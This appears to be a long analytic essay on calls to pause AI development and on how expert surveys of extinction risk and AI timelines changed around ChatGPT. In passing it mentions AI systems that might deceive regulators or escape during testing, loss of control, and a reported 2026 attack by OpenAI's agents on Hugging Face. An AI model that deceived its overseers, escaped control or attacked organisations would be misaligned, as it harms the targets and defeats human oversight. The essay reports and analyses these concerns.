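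Grace answered that societies often hold back valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear energy, out of caution. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. She also thought countries can coordinate without a world government, since stigma and similar local laws can change behaviour in many places at once. She had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved much more thought.

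The essay came out after ChatGPT, but Grace had been arguing about the subject for many months, and she had the impression that people tended to move towards her view. The idea was therefore already gaining some support before ChatGPT's release.

Grace gave no probability, but she wrote that about half of surveyed AI researchers were more pessimistic than she was, and that the median researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. Her own estimate was therefore probably close to that range. In 2020, the median estimate among safety specialists was 10% for a broader set of outcomes, so Grace was apparently no more worried than they were.

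### The six-month letter and the demand for a full halt

The first mass appeal came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly.

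Fortune counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. DW also named the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with researchers at DeepMind. The total later reached 31,810.

The letter gives no probability of catastrophe. It lists propaganda and job losses before the loss of control over civilisation, so someone with a p(doom) near zero could sign it in good conscience. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff had written the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and others. Other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign, and not all of them fully agreed with it. Pranksters had also added some false names before FLI improved its checks.

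Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of war. He gave no percentage, but wrote that everyone would die if development continued.

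Anyone who used signatures to measure worry would thus miss one of the most worried people in the field.

The six months passed without a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) then emphasized government regulation instead.

### PauseAI and the debate among effective altruists

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, founded the campaign group PauseAI in 2023. Holly Elmore founded its American branch, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In September 2023 she organised a protest at Meta's San Francisco office against the irreversible spread of AI models. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob discuss whether such protests are a good idea.

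Elmore wanted a global pause on the most advanced models until it was safe to continue. Her main aim was to make companies prove their products were safe, instead of leaving everyone else to prove they were dangerous. This argument doesn't require a high p(doom), because most people would expect a company to rule out even a 5% chance of killing everyone. Elmore had not worked on AI safety before she took up the campaign, so at least some of the new advocacy came from people new to the field.

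The same month, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the EA Forum about pausing AI. Scott Alexander summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible, whether it would help, and what the word meant. Alexander sorted their positions into five groups:

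- **Simple pause.** Companies stop for six months or some other fixed period, as in the FLI letter.
- **Surgical pause.** The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows.
- **Regulatory pause.** Development stops until governments have set up an agency that can test new models and refuse to approve them.
- **Total stop.** Development stops for as long as possible, because dangerous systems might deceive a regulator or escape during testing.
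- **No pause.** Development continues at its current speed.

Nobody in the debate defended the simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter asking for one. Alexander described the letter as a compromise that people signed to show support for some other position. A signature is therefore poor evidence even of which policy the signer preferred.

David Manheim argued for a regulatory pause. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, broadly agreed. He wanted countries and companies to halt large training runs through a multilateral agreement, though Alexander counted Bensinger as a defender of a total stop. Nora Belrose argued against any pause.

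### The case against a pause, and the replies

Belrose's central objection was that safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real systems. She expected progress to stall if a pause limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, as she thought it had before GPT-3, when researchers relied on theory. Alexander replied that the few alignment researchers he had asked still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. He recognised that this was thin evidence and wanted someone to survey the field. His reply could also become weaker over time, because researchers can run out of things to learn from one generation of models.

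Another objection concerns what happens when a pause ends. Computer chips would keep improving during it, so companies could afterwards make a sudden leap instead of a series of small steps. Critics call this stored-up potential an overhang. Belrose assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 2.5 years:

- After a six-month pause, the same money buys about 1.15 times as much computing power (2 to the power of 0.5 / 2.5).
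- After ten years, it buys 16 times as much.
- After twenty years, it buys 256 times as much.

On these figures, the overhang is a serious problem for a long pause but a small one for the pause FLI requested. Better training methods could add to the overhang. Elmore thought governments could limit the danger by raising the cap on computing power in scheduled steps, though this requires careful administration that Belrose doubted governments would provide.

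Opponents also expected a pause to hurt the most careful companies, which would be the most likely to obey it, while researchers who cared least about safety could move to countries that had not joined. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That answer doesn't cover longer pauses, for which Alexander suggested that governments could start negotiating immediately and sign only if enough others did. This would protect them from pausing alone, but it doesn't show that enough countries would sign.

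Both sides cited historical precedents. Gerald Monroe pointed out that many countries had built nuclear weapons despite the danger, while Manheim cited arms-control treaties, the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals and the ban on human cloning. Manheim ended up convinced that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued, but not that it was practically impossible.

Belrose and Matthew Barnett worried that a pause could be too effective. They argued that as computers improved, people could train dangerous systems on ever cheaper machines, so enforcing the ban might eventually require something like a global police state. Alexander thought this unlikely, since global treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign or the rules don't work. He was more concerned that red tape could unintentionally delay AI for decades, as housing regulation had blocked construction in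 California. Barnett objected that a local ban on housing can work even if other places allow construction, but an AI ban fails if someone can train the system in Switzerland.

A permanent halt has another drawback for people who expect great benefits from AI. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within 100 years. He would still consider a regulatory or surgical pause, because a short delay might make AI much safer without exposing humanity to those other dangers for long.

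These objections are strongest against a long ban that only some countries join. The best objection to a six-month pause is that it would achieve little, since companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

### MIRI turns to an international halt

In early 2024, MIRI announced that it had made policy and communications a higher priority than research. Its main policy goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

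MIRI said it changed its position because it had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might act. It had previously preferred to look for a technical solution, despite the lack of progress, because an international halt seemed so obviously difficult. The public's reaction in 2023 changed its mind. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader opened a United States Senate forum on AI by asking those present for their p(doom).

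MIRI published no probability of catastrophe. It called a technical solution in time very unlikely, and said that policy work was also very unlikely to succeed but had better prospects than any other plan it knew of. Invented numbers show how this can reverse a strategy with almost no effect on p(doom):

| | Alignment solved in time | International halt | Survival by either route | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
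| Before | 4% | 1% | about 5% | about 95% |
| After | 2% | 4% | about 6% | about 94% |

The totals in this example treat the two routes as independent. The organisation has good reason to shift its focus from research to campaigning, and it does so while becoming slightly less worried. This fits MIRI's slightly less bleak outlook at the time.

A MIRI staff member named Lisa disagreed with the new priorities, arguing in a footnote that research was the organisation's greater strength over the longer term, and that technical evidence aimed at government advisers and AI companies would do more than public campaigning. A commenter worried that if MIRI staked its reputation on alignment being hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, people would stop listening to its other warnings. Someone replying in MIRI's defence connected their advocacy closely to their estimate, saying they would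 be much less keen on government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time.

### A wider coalition

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to a general audience with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. The title is a conditional estimate, close to 100%, of the chance that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence, and they meant it to apply to methods like today's. It doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligence, and they wrote the book to make that less likely.

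In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described the signatories as a bipartisan coalition and reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. FLI later listed 134,015, more than four times the total for its 2023 letter. Both were open to the public, so the difference partly reflects how many people heard about them.

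Some of the support for a pause has come from inside AI companies since 2023. Besides Mostaque and the DeepMind researchers, Fortune named Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, among the signatories of that year's letter. The Future of Life Institute believed that the leading companies would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic later signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, though it didn't ask anyone to slow down. Since the 2023 letter, support for slowing down has therefore been weak evidence that someone is a rationalist or an effective altruist.

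| Call | Request | Backers | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, December 2022 | Consider slowing AI | Grace | None of her own; near the median AI researcher's 5–10% |
| FLI letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause above GPT-4 | 31,810 signatures | None |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Indefinite worldwide halt | Yudkowsky | No figure, but everyone dies if development continues |
| Elmore of PauseAI, 2023 | Global pause until AI is safe | Campaigners and protesters | Not needed for her argument |
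| EA Forum debate, September 2023 | No common request | Participants split five ways | About 20%, from Alexander's summary |
| MIRI, early 2024 | International halt, or an off switch | MIRI, with some internal dissent | No figure; a technical solution in time "very unlikely" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | International halt | The two authors | Near certainty, if anyone builds superintelligence |
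| FLI statement, October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence | 134,015 signatures | None |

### Does supporting a pause show a higher estimate?

Part of Grace's essay helps explain why people with the same p(doom) can disagree about slowing down. She imagined two players who each own 10 units and can pay 1 unit to build a powerful technology. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. But if anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance that both players lose all they have. The expected results for you are:

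| | Other player holds back | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

If the other player holds back, your best choice is to hold back too, but if they are going to build regardless, you lose less by building as well.

The result also depends on the probability of disaster, p. Building alone gives you a 1 − p chance of gaining 9 units and a p chance of losing 11, so it is worth 9 − 20p on average and beats holding back only if p is below 45%. If you count the disaster as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, that threshold falls to about 8%. But if the other player is certain to build, you do better by building whenever p is below 90%, however large the loss, because holding back no longer prevents the disaster.

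Two people who both put p at 20% could therefore disagree about a pause. One might support it because she thinks rivals would join and sees extinction as an enormous loss, while the other opposes it because he is sure rivals would carry on. Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers, but the case for a pause would depend on what rivals do even if the exact values were different.

Actual disagreements in the community followed a similar pattern. After Yudkowsky published his plan in TIME, one effective altruist wrote that it made sense for someone who put the risk from AI above 99%, but was insane for anyone who, like most experts, put it below 20%, because it risked nuclear war. Replying to a similar objection, another wrote that even a 10–20% risk could plausibly justify a response on that scale.

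Estimates still have some influence on people's positions. Manheim concluded from the EA Forum debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values, and that people who were optimistic about alignment opposed pausing. Belrose, who put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%, is an example. Support for a pause is therefore some evidence that a person's estimate isn't tiny, but Grace and Yudkowsky both argued for slowing AI even though their estimates were probably more than 80 percentage points apart.

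A *change* in someone's advocacy is even weaker evidence of a change in their estimate. Alexander had published reasons against slowing AI before Grace's essay, and by October 2023 he was willing to consider a pause. That month he put the risk at about 20%, compared with about 33% in March. The two figures may cover slightly different outcomes, and he presented the 20% as a figure he had given before, so his worry may not have fallen, but there is no sign that it rose. Yudkowsky once worried about alienating AI companies and later called for a worldwide shutdown in a national magazine, but he had lost most of his hope well before that article.

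If higher estimates don't explain most of the new advocacy, the main reason is probably that ChatGPT made the public more receptive. A more receptive public was one of MIRI's two reasons for turning to policy, and Elmore argued that ChatGPT had made it possible to discuss AI risk without sounding like science fiction. Yudkowsky wrote that he felt a flash of hope when he heard that people new to the subject often suggested that nobody should build AGI.

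Some people had also decided that speaking openly would do more good than staying quiet. ChatGPT can't have started this, because it began earlier, with "Death With Dignity" in April 2022 and Grace's conversations that year. A good reception then gave them reason to continue, and by 2024 MIRI regarded candour as a sensible default.

Changed beliefs also played some part. MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment, and some of its staff came to think, because of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that dangerous AI might need few or no further breakthroughs. Newcomers may have become worried and started campaigning at the same time. But these accounts come from the campaigners themselves, who may not know exactly what their motives were. None of them published a series of estimates that could be used to check the accounts.

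A survey could separate the explanations by asking for two estimates of AI risk, one if development continues as usual and one if governments enforce a pause. Someone who answers 60% to both has no reason to campaign for a pause, while someone who answers 15% and 5% has a strong one. If advocates' first estimate had stayed the same since 2022 and their second had fallen, they would have become more confident in a pause without becoming more worried about AI.

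## Measuring AI researchers outside the communities

Most AI researchers are neither rationalists nor effective altruists, and there is better evidence on how their views changed after ChatGPT than on how the communities' views did. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, who wrote the December 2022 essay on slowing down AI, led all four surveys.

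The second round ran from June to August 2022 and the third in October 2023, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those from 2016, and that both rounds went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, but they reworded many of the questions. In 2023 the organisers added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The wider pool departs slightly from the same-population rule, though the organisers found that it had no notable effect on opinion.

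The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, says the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. They kept 1,580 after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

### Two kinds of question about catastrophe

The older question, from 2016, concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The estimates are conditional on HLMI existing at some point. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

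In 2022 Grace's team added two direct questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One was general and had no time limit, and the other was about loss of control. In 2023 the team added a version with a 100-year limit.

The 2022 and 2023 results in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the 2024 results come from Portfolio. The combined row for 2023 is calculated from the three versions. Where the last column gives only a range, the range is inferred from the median. If the median is 10%, at least half the respondents answered 10% or more, and if it is 5%, fewer than half did.

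| Outcome | Round | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, given HLMI | 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Extremely bad, given HLMI | 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 2022 | 5% | 15.7% | Under half |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 41% to 50% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | Half or more |
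| The same, from loss of control | 2022 | 10% | 20.5% | Half or more |
| The same, from loss of control | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% to 50% |
| All three versions together | 2023 | 5% | 16.6% | 44% to 48% |
| All three versions together | 2024 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

Comparing answers to differently worded questions can produce a false trend. Comparing the 10% for loss of control in 2022 with the 5% for the general version in 2023 would suggest that worry had halved in the year of ChatGPT. Loss of control is the narrower outcome, so its estimates should be lower, yet they were higher in both years. In 2023 the two means differed by 3.2 points, more than two and a half standard errors, so the difference is probably an effect of the wording. Perhaps naming a specific way for things to go wrong makes disaster easier to imagine. The difference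 is larger than the change in either version's mean between 2022 and 2023.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a smaller error in citing the survey as showing a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. The question also covered disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%.

### How the median stood still while the extreme answers grew

The median estimate among surveyed researchers of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, found that the share who put that chance at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, or about 50 of the 559 people who answered that year.

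Both findings can be true, because the median doesn't change when people already above it raise their estimates. If six of 100 researchers raise their estimates from 20% to 60%, the mean rises by 2.4 percentage points and the median stays at 5%.

Round numbers make the median even less responsive. People tend to answer 5% or 10%, and hardly anyone answers 7%. The median therefore stays at 5% while fewer than half of respondents answer 10% or more, and jumps to 10% once more than half do. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points, but the median didn't change.

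The growth in extreme answers came before ChatGPT. We can't tell whether individual researchers became more pessimistic, because each round surveyed a largely new group in a fast-growing field. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so they could not have been in the 2016 sample. Newcomers with different views could have produced the whole increase.

Grace also warned against reading "median 5%" as meaning that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

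### Why the mean fell in 2023

The mean chance that AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between summer 2022 and October 2023. Taken alone, this suggests that they became less worried while the public was discovering chatbots. The samples were large enough that a fall of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The direct questions show no such fall. The mean rose by 0.5 points on the general version and dropped by 1.1 on the version about loss of control. The 2022 samples for these questions were small (149 and 162 people), so the 95% confidence intervals are wide: about −3.3 to +4.3 points for the change on the general version and −5.6 to +3.4 for the change on the loss-of-control version. A five-point fall is outside the first interval but just inside the second.

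*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the average probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell slightly. Respondents had shifted some probability towards the middle of the scale, which is different from becoming more optimistic. This is one reason to put more weight on the direct questions.

The second reason is an inconsistency in the 2023 answers. Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, but the average answer was 16.6% for extinction or disempowerment and only 9% for an extremely bad outcome, even though the organisers' example of an extremely bad outcome was extinction. The answers could be consistent if people expected AI weaker than HLMI to cause the disaster, or thought permanent disempowerment might not be extremely bad, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. More likely, people give the worst outcome a smaller number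 when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore had little visible effect on these researchers' estimates within a year. Their answers to the direct questions are consistent with a small rise, a small fall or no change.

### The higher median in December 2024

The median answer to the general version of the direct question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, a shift of 0.75 in log-odds, but the rest of the distribution moved much less. With all three versions combined, the share answering 10% or more rose by three to seven points, from between 44% and 48% to 51%, which took it just past half. The mean rose by 1.6 points. If answers were spread as widely in 2024 as in 2023, that is about two standard errors, so it could be a small real increase or chance.

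The rise from 46% to 51% could also come from a change in who replied, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Suppose the true share of researchers whose estimate was 10% or more was 46% in both years, and the 2023 sample reflected it accurately. The 2024 survey would still have found 51% if researchers in that group were about 1.2 times as likely to reply as everyone else, a difference that would be hard to detect.

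These figures are easy to misdate because their publication was delayed. They appeared in September 2026, during a run of public warnings from AI company staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported them alongside accounts of that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, although the respondents had answered 19 months before the attack.

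### Expected dates moved much more than expected danger

Researchers did change their minds about when powerful AI will arrive. Grace's team combined the individual forecasts into a single date by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of being possible.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Not compared here |
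| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years before ChatGPT, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. These dates depend on how the question is asked. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but the forecasts for the two were 69 years apart in 2023. Respondents who were asked to name a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who were asked to name a probability for each year gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the combined date depends on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to merge the curves.

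The shift is still hard to dismiss as an artefact, since even the longer of the two 2023 figures (34 years) was shorter than the combined 2022 figure (37 years). But the shift was concentrated in the distant forecasts. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both years, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

The risk estimates could stay flat even as respondents expected HLMI sooner, because the questions depended little on when it would arrive. Respondents to the older question assumed HLMI would be built, so an earlier date had no direct effect on their answers. Two of the three direct versions had no time limit, and the third covered the next 100 years, a period that easily includes both forecast dates, 2060 and 2047. Earlier dates would have raised these estimates only if respondents also thought that a faster arrival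 made AI more dangerous.

Their views on what would follow HLMI barely changed either. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty. The median respondent also consistently gave the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" about an even chance of being broadly correct. ChatGPT seems to have changed these researchers' estimates of when powerful AI would arrive much more than their expectations of what it would do.

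### The dispute over who answered

The most common criticism of the surveys is that most people invited don't respond, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. Grace answered this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mainly with figures from 2023.

She considers a 15% response rate normal or good for a survey of this size. A review of 199 surveys by Hamilton (2003) found a median of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. The response rate doesn't settle the matter, because a typical rate can still produce a biased sample, so her more specific evidence is more important:

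- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers offered $50 for taking part, which should attract people who don't care about the subject.
- About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried of all, and another 5% of equally unworried people had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%.
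- Only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety researchers.
- Respondents who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little gave extinction or disempowerment the same 5% median as the whole group.

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If we remove the 10.3% from the third point and assume they all answered 5% or more, the share among the rest is (57.8 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) ≈ 53%. That is still more than half, so the median would stay at 5% or above, though the mean could change more.

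None of this is direct evidence about the 85% who never replied. In 2024 Grace provided a link where people who declined could explain why, and only 12 did so. Two said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve people are too few to support any estimate, but their answers show that some sceptics stay away on purpose. Other gaps in participation would bias the results the opposite way, towards lower risk. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply than average, and those who did reply gave higher risk estimates.

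Grace makes a strong case for the claim that matters most to her, that a median of about 5% doesn't come from a few AI safety enthusiasts. The results were flat between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after ChatGPT's release. This would be misleading only if a real change in opinion had happened to cancel out a change in who replied.

### The dispute over who asked

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction questions and to the survey's links with effective altruism. Critics of that movement say its focus on speculative futures distracts from harm AI already does, including discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights.

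Grace does have links to these communities. She has argued publicly for considering a slowdown, and some of the survey invitations she sent in 2022 carried the logo of MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. She says she tried several combinations of logos, including none, and that response rates were 8–9% for each before reminders raised them. She admits this was not a careful experiment. She also points out that the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, when few researchers had heard of AI Impacts.

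On framing, Grace replies that four differently worded questions all had medians of 5% or 10%, and that half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction. But all four questions name extinction and ask for a percentage, so they don't test a very different format. Karger and colleagues (2023) tested one on college graduates by first giving them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asking for the risk in the form "1 in X". The answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

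Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% really mean something like one in a million. Someone who believed that and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers were confused attempts at tiny probabilities too. Researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, even though they had more chances to compare AI with other rare disasters. These are good replies, but they rely on what seems plausible, and nobody seems to have tried the other format on AI researchers.

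She also concedes that experts' forecasts are inconsistent enough that she would treat them only as rough estimates. She acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, because the direct questions include disempowerment. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun against the field

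The survey's median stayed flat, but well-known figures publicly warned about AI in 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. That year, Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%.

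The October 2023 respondents therefore had five months to hear about the statement, yet their estimates were much the same as those from 2022. One explanation is that the statement expressed a concern that was already common. In summer 2022, before ChatGPT, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. A researcher whose estimate stayed at 10% could easily have said nothing in 2022 and signed in 2023, once colleagues were signing.

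The famous researchers are also less unusual than they appear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hinton at 10–20%, Bengio at 20% and LeCun below 0.01%, so Bengio's estimate is at least 2,000 times LeCun's. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles from December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Hinton and Bengio fall between the median and the upper quartile, well inside the middle half of their profession. LeCun is in the bottom quarter, where he has plenty of company. (The definitions vary, so this placement is approximate.)

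None of the three gave a comparable estimate before ChatGPT, and Hinton's later remarks show how hard it is to track one person's estimates over time. In September 2026, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quoted him as telling the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable. That figure matches the bottom of his earlier range, but it covers only extinction within ten years, so it may reflect more worry than 10–20% for a broader outcome with no deadline. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the number. Bengio has said his expected dates moved from decades or centuries away to perhaps a few years, the same kind of change the surveys found.

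Sceptics still had substantial support in the field after the statement. In October 2023, 55% of the respondents who answered a question about people's concerns over future AI risks thought those concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Some of them must also have given extinction at least a 5% chance. These respondents may have thought the public feared the wrong things, or the right things for bad reasons.

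Despite their concern, respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, 35% said slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster progress. In 2024, the figures were 34% for each. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%, so the main change was among people who already favored slower progress. Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority rose slightly, from 70% to 72%.

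### What other recent surveys add

AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which have published less at these conferences in recent years. Their staff have given some high estimates. According to SMARTmania, the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda, who had once refused to give an interviewer a number, said at least 10% and called that absurdly high. Palisade found these people through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

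O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, with a response rate of 4%. Portfolio reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Someone can give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about misinformation, so this result is compatible with a median of 5% or 10%. AI Impacts' respondents ranked the dangers in a similar order. In 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

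MIT researchers got much gloomier results in late 2025 when they surveyed 272 AI researchers, policy advisers and other specialists. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, and a disaster on that scale could leave nearly everyone alive and in charge of their future. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs expert panels, which use narrower definitions.

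The news site Cybernews ran the most recent poll, a small one of 103 published AI researchers, between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping development.

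That seems far above the 34% who preferred slower progress in December 2024, but the questions differed. With 103 respondents, each percentage also has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, even if the sample was random. Almost half of respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and about 10% expected its effect to be extremely negative. That 10% is the share of people who thought this outcome most likely, so it can't be added to AI Impacts' series of average probabilities.

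## Putting the same questions to worried experts and sceptical forecasters

The surveys of safety specialists and of AI researchers used different questions, so part of any gap between their results may come from the wording. In each of two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge predictions, asked worried experts and sceptical forecasters the same question over the same few months. Any gap between their answers must therefore come from what the participants believed and how FRI chose them.

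The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, thirty days before ChatGPT's release, so the tournament provides a baseline. A smaller project followed in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 came out.

### The tournament of 2022

The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction, so that together they would converge on good estimates. Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams.

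Organisers can't pay people for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 FRI used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best scored highest. FRI also gave prizes to participants who explained their reasoning well in writing.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports the final medians below. Catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The last column is calculated from the medians.

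| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 3.56 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1.97 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.84 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 5.30 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 3.61 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.09 |

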